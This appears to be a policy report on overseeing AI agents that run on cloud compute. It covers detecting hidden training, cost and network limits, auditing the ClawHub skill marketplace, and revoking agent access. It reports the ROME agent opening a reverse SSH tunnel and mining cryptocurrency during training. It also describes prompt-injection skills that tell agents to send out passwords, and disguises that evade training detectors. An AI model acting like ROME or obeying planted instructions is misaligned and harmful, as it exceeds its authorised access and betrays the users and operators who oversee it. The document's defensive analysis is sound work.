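Verification depends on distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model). Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that recognised different kinds of AI work with 95 percent accuracy, mostly on examples that researchers had generated themselves, but warn that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an honest customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification as an open research question, and several researchers tested it in 2026.

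Training leaves traces because it involves more work than inference. Both start with a forward pass, in which the chip runs the model on some text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates corrections, and then an update to the model's weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update causes a brief, deep dip in power.

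Both of these studies taught a classifier with examples of AI training and other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training in the power supply of a simulated data centre.

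| Study | Measurement | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cables | 930 five-second recordings of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on the chip's power cables | 23.4 hours of recordings of one chip running a small model | All 188 hidden episodes detected, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected |
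| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for the whole site | Simulated data | At least 96% detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's test comes closest to a cloud company's situation. It uses nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, that all recent Nvidia chips have and that can be read without slowing the customer's work. They consider, among other evaders, a cloud customer who controls the software on a machine but not the provider's underlying systems. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of work that wasn't training. At that rate, checking 10,000 customers who weren't training anything would produce about 306 false alarms.

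The lower detection rates in Rahman and Tajdari's study come from tests in which an evader who knew how the classifier worked used disguises. After the researchers trained the classifier on examples of those disguises, it detected them all. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the machine's software could also forge the counters, which is a bigger problem for a regulator inspecting a data centre than for a cloud company checking its tenants. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the machine nor the chip can be trusted.

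With Kimpson's method, the provider doesn't need examples of every kind of misuse, but it does need a clean recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Cloud customers also change what they run from week to week, which would probably cause many more alarms than one chip repeating a few declared tasks.

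Disguising a training run to avoid detection takes extra time or compute. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well. This overhead might deter a company from secretly training a frontier model, but not someone with a small job.

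None of these methods separates a malicious agent from an honest one, because both normally use a model that is already trained. The methods could help if a customer claimed to be running an agent but was secretly altering a model, for example to remove its safeguards. Low-rank adaptation can do this with little compute by training a small set of added weights, but when mixed with ordinary inference, it was the hardest disguise to detect in the work by Rahman and Tajdari and in that by Gargiulo and Kulp.

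### The ROME case at Alibaba

Network traffic has already exposed a rogue agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks in a sandbox and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, suspecting misconfigured controls on outbound traffic or a break-in from outside.

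The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's alert times with their own records and found that the unusual traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed the agent taking the steps that led to the connections.

In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This encrypted connection lets the outside machine send commands to the server, and because it starts inside the server, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The agent had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

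The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. Why it did so is less clear. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, but they don't report how much the agent mined or who controlled the outside address.

The research team would have passed a know-your-customer check, and chip use alone would have been weak evidence of misuse, since training servers are supposed to be busy. The team needed both the firewall's alerts and its own records of the agent's actions to find the cause. A cloud company normally has only the alerts, so it would have to pass them to the customer and rely on the customer to investigate.

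### Limits that need no judgement about intent

A provider or customer can also limit what an agent can do without working out whether it is malicious, hijacked or mistaken. Two cases in InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* show why such limits have to take effect quickly.

In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and told it to port-scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services. It then applied its setup file repeatedly, which duplicated everything. The account's owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the community estimated that a machine costing $5 a month could have done the job.

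In the other case, attackers took access keys from a machine at a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, received a $14,000 charge for a single day.

A spending cap on AWS may take effect only after the money has been spent, because the budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. A request to start a machine appears in the activity log much sooner, within minutes.

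Limits on machine types work sooner still, because the cloud refuses the request. If the DN42 agent's account had allowed only small machines, the agent could not have rented any of the five large ones. The account also needs a limit on the number of machines, since an agent in a loop could otherwise rent hundreds of small ones. The two limits together put a ceiling on the cost of machines:

Maximum cost = machines allowed × price per hour × hours until someone notices

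With ten machines at $0.10 an hour, a full day's delay would cost no more than $24. These limits would not have protected the agency, because the thieves used models instead of renting machines. InfoQ recommends allowing an application to call only the models it needs. The agency had designed its chatbot for Haiku, one of the cheaper Claude models, but its keys worked for every model on Bedrock.

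Outbound traffic can have similar limits. If a sandbox blocks outbound connections by default, the agent can reach only destinations on an approved list, such as a model API and a library of software packages. Port scans, connections to mining services and tunnels to unknown addresses would then fail, whatever the agent's reason for trying them. This also protects outsiders if an attacker takes over the sandbox, as happened to a third party's sandbox in the Hugging Face intrusion. The block has to be enforced outside the machine, because an agent that controls the machine could change any settings on it. The list should also be short, since an approved service might pass data on to an unapproved one.

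Blocking all traffic except to listed sites works much better for a coding agent than for the consultant's travel agent, which may need to visit hotel websites that nobody thought to list. An agent that commits fraud from one small machine, using only approved services, would stay within all these limits.

### The confidentiality objection

Customers have good reason to worry about a cloud company watching their rented machines, which may hold trade secrets or medical records. Heim and Egan warned that requirements that significantly affected privacy would provoke a backlash from industry and make American cloud companies less attractive. They proposed relying on data that providers already hold, as in their scheme for customer checks. Rahman and Tajdari similarly argue that their counters measure only the physical effects of computing and give no access to a customer's model, data or code.

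This answer is convincing for billing records but less so for detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers worked out a model's design and weights from physical signals, or reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. Readings taken once a second probably reveal much less than a probe sampling ten million times a second. Network records are also sensitive, because the addresses that a law firm's machines contact may reveal its clients.

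Some customers rent machines with confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory while it runs so that the provider cannot read the customer's code, prompts, data or model weights. The provider can still see how many machines the customer rents, how long they run, how much electricity they draw and where their traffic goes, because it supplies the machines, power and network. A firewall could still flag connections like ROME's, and spending limits would still work. But the provider could not look inside the machine to find out what caused an alert, so it would have to ask the customer or shut the machine down.

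Heim and colleagues suggest that the same technology could let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest, although this would need further development. For example, a customer might prove that a machine was running an approved version of an agent, but a hijacked agent could also pass that test.

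## Screening the marketplaces that supply agents with skills, tools and models

An agent on a rented computer may misbehave because of a skill that its user installed from a marketplace weeks earlier. ClawHub, the public skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, is the best documented of these marketplaces. Several outside groups have audited it, and its operator has published results from its own scanners.

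### Why a skill is harder to scan than ordinary software

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language what the skill is for and how the agent should carry it out. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and settings. When the agent decides a skill suits its task, it loads SKILL.md into the model's input and follows the instructions.

Scanners for ordinary software look for known malware or for code that does something dangerous. A malicious skill may contain neither. Suppose a fare-comparison skill includes an instruction to send the user's saved passwords to a certain address "so that the airline can confirm the account". The attack needs no code of its own, because the agent already has the tools to read files and send messages. OpenClaw acknowledges that such an instruction won't trigger a virus signature.

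Whether an action is harmful also depends on the skill's purpose. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner built at the Chinese company Tencent, gives the example of reading a file of access keys. This may be legitimate for a skill that manages settings but is suspicious for an unrelated one. A scanner therefore has to compare what a skill does with its stated purpose.

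Many attacks combine malicious code with instructions to the agent. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91 percent also used prompt injection, which can persuade an agent to run code that a person would reject.

### The audits of early 2026

ClawHub initially did very little vetting. Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish a skill, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

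At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign. These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and similar products. Their documentation told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Twenty-nine had names resembling "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it. A skill outside the campaign posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an external address.

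Other audits found far fewer malicious skills.

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely | 1.9% |

The audits used different copies of the registry and different criteria, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that their count is too low. The share of malicious skills also depends heavily on how many a few attackers published. VPN Central reports that researchers traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi's figure therefore does not mean that one in eight skill publishers was a criminal.

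### From upload to removal

OpenClaw's first response was a feature for reporting skills, which it added on 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. Automatic scanning followed within days. A new fare-comparison skill would now go through roughly these steps:

1. Account: The publisher signs in and uploads the skill's files.
2. Scan: ClawHub packs the files together and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal, a service that combines about seventy antivirus engines. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of the package, ClawHub uploads it, and an AI model there summarises what the skill does. Other scanners examine it too.
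3. Verdict: ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, uses an AI model to weigh the scanners' results and judge whether the skill's contents fit its stated purpose.
4. Listing: The skill's page shows the result. ClawHub blocks downloads of a skill it judges malicious, but leaves a suspicious one available with a warning.
5. Installation: The consultant decides whether to trust the result and installs the skill.
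6. Report: Any signed-in user can report the skill. ClawHub also rescans active skills every day.
7. Takedown: Staff can hide the listing, remove one version or ban the publisher. The publisher can request a new scan or appeal.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* distinguishes the audit result from a risk level, which describes how much power a skill has. A skill that posts to a company's website might be labelled "Review" with medium risk although nothing suggests it is malicious. Separating the two is sensible, since many useful skills need passwords or the ability to run commands. But it leaves the hardest decision to users, who may not understand the findings or may let an agent install skills for them.

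### Malicious skills that passed the new checks

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and told users to install another program, just as the skills in Koi's audit had. One had received a "Pass" and the other had no verdict. A third skill was still available in mid-May, although another research team had exposed it in March. These failures are worse than missing a new kind of attack, because the method or the skill itself was already known.

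The other two made money for their publishers through the agent's ordinary abilities. One offered advice on banks and brokers, but its instructions had the agent always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the advice at any time. The second got agents to pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the skill's operator would buy first at the lowest price. A virus scanner would find little wrong with either skill.

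Attackers can also design packages that some scanners skip or misread.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. Readers cannot work out from these five skills how often the screening fails, because Unit 42 did not publish how many skills it examined or how many malicious ones ClawHub had blocked. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi.

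### What three scanners flagged among 67,453 skills

A much larger study, *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026), compared what three scanners had found in 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026. Staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA conducted the study.

VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation. The second scanner performs static analysis, which searches the code and text for patterns, such as dangerous commands, without running anything. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and an AI model to assess the skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. Its flags are advisory and mean that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that it will.

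| Flagged by | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| Exactly two scanners | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three scanners | 468 | 0.69% |

For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. Static analysis and SkillSpector had the highest overlap:

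3,511 flagged by both ÷ 33,779 flagged by either = 10.4%

The overlap was 9.4 percent between VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 6.5 percent between VirusTotal and static analysis. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scanners agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.045 to 0.082.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434, the overlap would have been only 13.5 percent. It actually flagged 79 percent of them, compared with 49 percent of all skills, so the two scanners agree more than the 10.4 percent overlap suggests.

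The low overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis is more informative. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap could have reached 85 percent. It was only 6.5 percent, so they are clearly finding mostly different things.

#### What the disagreement shows about accuracy

If two scanners flag none of the same skills, that alone doesn't show whether their results are useful. Suppose a registry has 100 skills, ten of them malicious. If one scanner flags only five of the malicious skills and another flags only the other five, their overlap is zero, but together they have found every malicious skill with no false positives. If each had instead flagged a different five harmless skills, their overlap would also be zero, but both would be useless.

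Scanners can disagree about a skill without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. VirusTotal checks whether a package contains known malware, while SkillSpector rates how much harm the skill could do. One skill in the study copies meeting notes using the owner's existing login. ClawScan judged it clean, but SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for skills that ClawScan judged clean. Both assessments are reasonable, since the skill has considerable access and openly discloses how it uses that access.

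Agreement is not proof of accuracy either, because all the scanners can miss the same attack.

ClawScan judged 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. These verdicts are automated, and the published data contains no human labels to check them against, so the study doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious. The verdicts can still show what would happen if ClawHub blocked skills based on the scanners' flags alone.

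| Blocking rule | Skills blocked | Of the 206 judged malicious | Of the 41,743 judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags it | 5,225 | 150 | 1,847 |
| Static analysis flags it | 4,434 | 26 | 1,355 |
| SkillSpector flags it | 32,856 | 14 | 13,633 |
| Any scanner flags it | 35,600 | 156 | 15,273 |
| All three flag it | 468 | At most 14 | Not published |

Blocking every skill flagged by any scanner would remove more than half the registry and still leave 50 of the skills judged malicious. Blocking only the skills flagged by all three scanners would leave at least 192 of those judged malicious. Koc and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single scanner should decide, and that people should review disputed cases.

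The table can't be used to rank the scanners, though, because the AI model that gives the verdicts, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, receives the scanners' results first. VirusTotal's 150 may therefore partly reflect how much VirusTotal's results influence the model.

SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the malicious skills it assessed. The other 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, so the count doesn't show that it misses 93 percent of malicious skills. Koc and colleagues take the 14 as a sign that SkillSpector examines instructions and not malware, but 14 results are too few to show how well it detects malicious skills.

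### Testing a scanner on skills with known labels

To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,520 labeled cases from skills on several marketplaces and used it to test Tencent's scanner with nine AI models. Depending on the model, the scanner caught 94.9 to 99.7 percent of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 1.2 to 18.7 percent of harmless ones.

The scanner did very well, but the reported rates imply that about 70 percent of the benchmark's cases are harmful. In a marketplace where malicious skills are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be wrong. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. With the model that produced the fewest false positives, the scanner would catch about 96 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 119 harmless ones. With GPT-5.5, which produced the most, it would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 1,850.

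ClawScan also uses GPT-5.5, but with different instructions and more evidence, so its error rate could be quite different. Tencent's scanner may do worse on other data, since its developers wrote the benchmark. OpenClaw has since added the scanner's findings to the evidence ClawScan uses.

A mistaken flag does less harm if it leads to human review than if it triggers an automatic block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding back any skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. In their audit, 13.4 percent of skills had one. At that rate, ClawHub's staff would have had to review about 9,000 of the 67,453 skills in the May snapshot, and then keep up with new uploads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw several hundred new skills a day in February.

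Yang and colleagues' scanner reads skills but never runs them. Running a skill in a sandbox and watching what the agent does would give better evidence, according to Koc and colleagues, but would be expensive for a whole registry. It could also miss behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances.

### Registries of models and tool servers

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The next month, someone published a fake version on Hugging Face under the name "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The repository included a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers.

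The fake version reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026). Hugging Face removed it after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) says the download count was probably inflated, so nobody knows how many people ran the program. The inflated count may have helped the attack by making the repository look popular and therefore safe.

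Hugging Face already used VirusTotal, but OpenClaw describes that arrangement as a lookup of file hashes. A lookup can identify only files that somebody has analysed before, so it is weak against new attacks. Comparing the model's description with those of well-known models might have caught this attack. But honest developers also copy descriptions when they publish modified versions of a model, so staff would have to check the matches.

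Tool servers are harder to screen than skills or models. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server provides a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The model trusts these descriptions, so a malicious one can redirect the agent much as a skill can. Yang and colleagues note that an auditor of a running server may see only the descriptions and the tools' responses, not the code. Their system calls the tools with test inputs and checks the responses for harm. This can expose a tool that returns someone else's files, but not one that works correctly while secretly keeping a copy of everything it receives.

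The server's owner can also change a description after the registry has approved it. Agent software could guard against this by saving the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. But this would not detect a change in the server's hidden code.

Some marketplaces highlight a smaller selection of products. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, another skill marketplace. They caution that this is not a fair comparison with all of ClawHub, because they did not scan the rest of skills.sh, which lists more than a million skills. They also found malicious skills with many downloads, so popularity alone is a poor test of safety.

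### Verifying publishers and signing packages

Stronger publisher checks would probably have made the early attacks on ClawHub more difficult. A one-week-old GitHub account is easy to get. One attacker published 677 packages from a single account, so a limit on uploads by new publishers would have helped without requiring proof of identity.

To detect impersonation, registry staff need to know who is entitled to a name. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how an organisation can claim a name, which staff can then transfer or hide. The process relies on the organisation noticing the impersonation. Reserving the names of well-known companies would prevent the most obvious cases, but an attacker can still choose a similar name, as happened with the false OpenAI repository.

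A verified publisher can still make an unsafe skill. ClawScan flagged a television-control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because it could also accept commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. Koc and colleagues saw no malice in the skill. An attacker could also steal a trusted publisher's account, as thieves do with API keys.

Signing would address tampering, because the agent's software could check before installation that nobody had altered the package since the publisher or registry signed it. ClawHub had proposed signing but had not yet introduced it when Koc and colleagues published their study. Signing would not have stopped the campaign that Koi found, because the attackers uploaded their own malicious packages and could have signed them.

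A signature also doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for the website Moltbook that downloaded its instructions again on every run, so whoever controlled the website could change how every user's agent behaved without a new review. They recommend that skills contain everything they need and leave updates to the marketplace, which could then scan and sign each version.

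### Restricting what a skill can do

Limiting a skill's permissions could prevent harm even when the scanner and the publisher check fail. ClawHub asks publishers to declare which permissions a skill needs, and its audit checks whether those permissions fit the skill's purpose. But a declaration restricts a skill only if the agent's software enforces it. Unit 42 found no isolation between a skill and its agent, so an installed skill can use all of the agent's access.

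*ClawdPwned* proposes permission lists, limits on which passwords and keys each skill can read, and requiring the user to confirm individual actions. The fare-comparison skill, for example, might be allowed to contact three airlines but not to read saved passwords. An agent that tried to obey the instruction to send those passwords elsewhere would then fail. The same limits would have stopped the weather tool that Koi found.

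Limits on a skill are harder to enforce for its instructions than for its code. A script can run in its own sandbox, but a skill's instructions enter the same model input as the user's request and everything else the agent has read. The software can't easily determine which of them led to an action. It could apply the skill's limits to the whole agent while the skill is in use, but this would interfere with tasks that need several skills at once.

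Permissions also don't help when the harm is in what the agent says. The skill that steered users toward commission-paying banks only needed to fetch a list of products and answer questions, as an honest financial adviser skill might.

### Recalling installed copies

A takedown stops new installations but doesn't remove the copies people already have. According to Tessl's *ClawHub moderation*, a copy of the registry's staff guide, staff can permanently remove one version and make a remaining safe version the current one. The consultant's computer may still hold the removed version. Under OpenClaw's public rules, users should not install hidden or revoked releases, but the rules provide no way to delete existing copies.

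Removed skills may keep spreading. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* found in February that deleting skills from the registry did not delete them from OpenClaw's public code repository. People who copied the repository therefore still received the malicious skills.

Some security tools partly fill this gap. Koi offers a skill that checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. VirusTotal (2026) describes an add-on for OpenClaw that scans files on the user's computer and can quarantine known malicious files. But each tool protects only people who install it, and people who installed a malicious skill without checking it are probably among the least likely to install a security tool.

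A built-in recall would work better. The agent's software could regularly download a list of revoked skills, disable any the user has installed, and tell the user why. The registry would not need to record who installed what. The list would need a signature, because an attacker who could alter it could disable legitimate skills or remove a malicious one from it.

Even a perfect recall would come too late for some users. Unit 42 notes that some early malicious skills set up scheduled tasks that kept running after the user removed the skill. Removing a skill also doesn't protect passwords it has already stolen. A recall notice therefore has to include instructions for the consultant to check the computer for other malware and replace every password and key that the agent could reach.

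## Stopping an agent once it is detected

A marketplace can withdraw a malicious skill, but it can't switch off an agent that has already installed the skill. Other operators have to do that, and each controls only part of what the agent uses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, divides the work by role. The organisation running the agent disconnects the affected tools, the model provider revokes API access or restricts what agents can do, and the target of an attack may need help to identify the attacker and deal with the police.

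### From a speed limit to a police report

The table lists the main actions from mild to severe, with typical times.

| Action | Who can take it | How fast | What it leaves running | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Any operator that receives its requests | Seconds | Everything, at a lower rate | Yes |
| Ask the principal to confirm | The agent's software, a wallet or a website | As fast as the person answers | Sometimes other actions from the same step | Yes |
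| Remove a permission | The principal or the service that granted it | Seconds, or whenever the service next checks | Other permissions and work already accepted | Yes |
| Revoke a key | Its owner or issuer | Seconds to nearly half an hour | Other keys and some open sessions | Yes if disabled, usually not if deleted |
| Suspend the account | The operator that holds it | Usually minutes | Accounts with other operators | Yes, but not the lost work |
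| Isolate the machine | The cloud company or its customer | Minutes | Copies on other machines | Yes, unless someone deletes the machine |
| Remove the package | The marketplace | Minutes for new downloads | Installed copies | Yes |
| Refer the case to the police | Usually the victim or an operator | Days to years | Everything, until somebody acts | No |

Mild actions suit doubtful cases because they do little harm if the agent turns out to be legitimate. If a bank cuts an agent from ten login attempts a second to one a minute, guessing a password takes 600 times as long, but a legitimate agent that needs one login is barely affected. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that platforms suspend an agent before a full review only when the risk is immediate and severe. Otherwise, the agent's provider would get notice and a chance to fix the problem.

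*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents edit, also escalates from warnings to rate limits, suspension and then bans. It treats these penalties mainly as containment, because an agent that doesn't remember a penalty won't learn from it. A warning is therefore useful only if it reaches a person who can repair the agent.

An operator can also stop one agent without stopping the system around it. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream, which sells software for this, compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has failed. JetStream isolates the agent and restarts it. That works for an agent stuck in a loop, but if a malicious skill caused the problem, the agent has to restart without that skill.

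### What a pause or cancellation leaves running

Few organisations stop an agent automatically. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Only 11 percent said their organisation automatically blocks an agent's action when it goes beyond the agent's job, while 38 percent wait for human approval and 24 percent only log the action. The announced figures do not account for the other 27 percent. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a companion survey, commissioned by another vendor, which found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53 percent of organisations.

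An approval step works only if the agent waits for the answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six open-source frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop. Five of them can ask a person to approve an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could go through while the request was pending. The consultant might reject a $700 flight and find that the agent had already booked the hotel. Khan also found that some actions finished after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout.

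How often actions slip past the pause depends on the task. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault stayed hidden, but planted instructions could trigger it reliably. Khan's remedy routes actions through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't hold an action that bypasses it.

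Work that an agent has handed to others may continue after the agent's own program stops. Suppose a consultant's agent has reserved a room and left a booking request in a travel company's queue. The consultant cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. The travel company can still complete the booking because it accepted the request earlier. Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to argue that a successful cancellation doesn't prove that an agent has lost its authority.

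In Zhu and Wang's design, every service that can complete an action must refuse new work that relies on the withdrawn authority and account for the work it had already accepted. The consultant then learns whether the authority has ended or that its status is unknown. A service that doesn't answer is never counted as stopped. In their tests, a late action went through when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority centrally, but failed when the service itself refused it. The tests used simulated services that followed the design, and real airlines and hotels would have to adopt it for it to work with them.

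### How long revoked access keeps working

An API key can keep working for several minutes after its owner deletes it. Aikido, a security company, created Google API keys, deleted them and kept sending requests. Over ten trials, the keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, and one worked for 23 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. Aikido says that Google's console doesn't show that a deleted key still works. TechRadar's *You have no way to revoke it faster or confirm when it stops working* reports that Google attributed the problem to propagation delay, the time a change takes to reach all its servers. One thief ran up $82,000 in two days on a stolen Google key. At that rate, 23 minutes of use would cost about $650.

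Replacing a cloud key doesn't end any temporary sessions its holder has opened with it, because those sessions have their own credentials. Kruse's *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, an older guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives their lifetime as between 15 minutes and 36 hours. AWS cannot revoke a temporary credential after issuing it, but it checks the credential's permissions at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. The key's owner can therefore make the credential useless by removing all its permissions.

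Ending a malicious agent's sessions can interrupt legitimate users' work. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that ending the sessions of a role (a named set of permissions) affects everyone who uses that role. They can all open new sessions afterward, so an attacker who still has the original key can return immediately.

Some software doesn't check permissions at every step. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose principal lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

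Revocation is harder still when an agent has passed authority to another agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this problem largely unsolved, because the second agent may hold a token that works without contacting its issuer. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify each other of a revocation almost immediately, but both services have to support it. Limiting how many times a permission can be used helps even when the notice arrives late. For example, a permission for two purchases of up to $600 each can't cost the consultant more than $1,200.

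Stopping an agent completely may go too far, since it may work for more than one client. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing one grant of authority at a time and stopping an agent only when no valid grant remains. If two clients withdraw their grants at the same moment, the system has to consider both withdrawals together. Otherwise, it might handle each withdrawal as if the other client's grant were still valid and leave the agent running.

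A contract can settle who pays for what happens after an agent's authority is revoked but before every system stops accepting its credentials. Blycha and colleagues propose agreements under which revoking an agent's authority legally invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. A hotel's computer might still accept an old token for a few minutes, but the agreement would determine the legal effect of any booking made with it.

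### One agent with three kinds of access

Suppose a planted hotel review hijacks the consultant's AI travel agent. The agent holds a model API key, a login to the consultant's cloud account and permission to spend $1,200. It has already paid $500 for a hotel that doesn't exist and started two extra machines that scan strangers' computers.

| If the consultant closes only | This stops | This continues |
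|---|---|---|
| The model key | New decisions made with that key | The scans, the machines' charges and access to the remaining $700 |
| The cloud account | The agent's program and the scans | Use of any model key or payment token that the attacker has copied |
| The payment permission | New purchases | The scans and calls to the model |

Closing the model key may not even stop the agent from making decisions. If the cloud account also offers models, as Amazon's Bedrock service does, the agent could switch to one of those. For this agent, a sensible order would be:

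1. Pause the payment permission. This takes little time, destroys no evidence and protects the remaining $700. The $500 payment may still go through, so the consultant also has to dispute it.
2. Disable the agent's cloud login, and then end the sessions opened with it. In the reverse order, the attacker could open a new session. Kruse recommends disabling credentials before deleting them, because the owner can restore a disabled one if an honest program turns out to need it.
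3. Cut the machines off from the network without switching them off, and copy their memory and disks. The memory may contain the planted instructions and any stolen keys, and it disappears when a machine shuts down.
4. Disable the model key and ask the provider to preserve its logs, which it might otherwise delete after 30 days. Since the machines are now isolated, any further attempt to use the key must come from a copy elsewhere.
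5. Search for other machines, new keys and scheduled tasks that the agent may have created. Then replace every credential it could read and restart it without the planted text.

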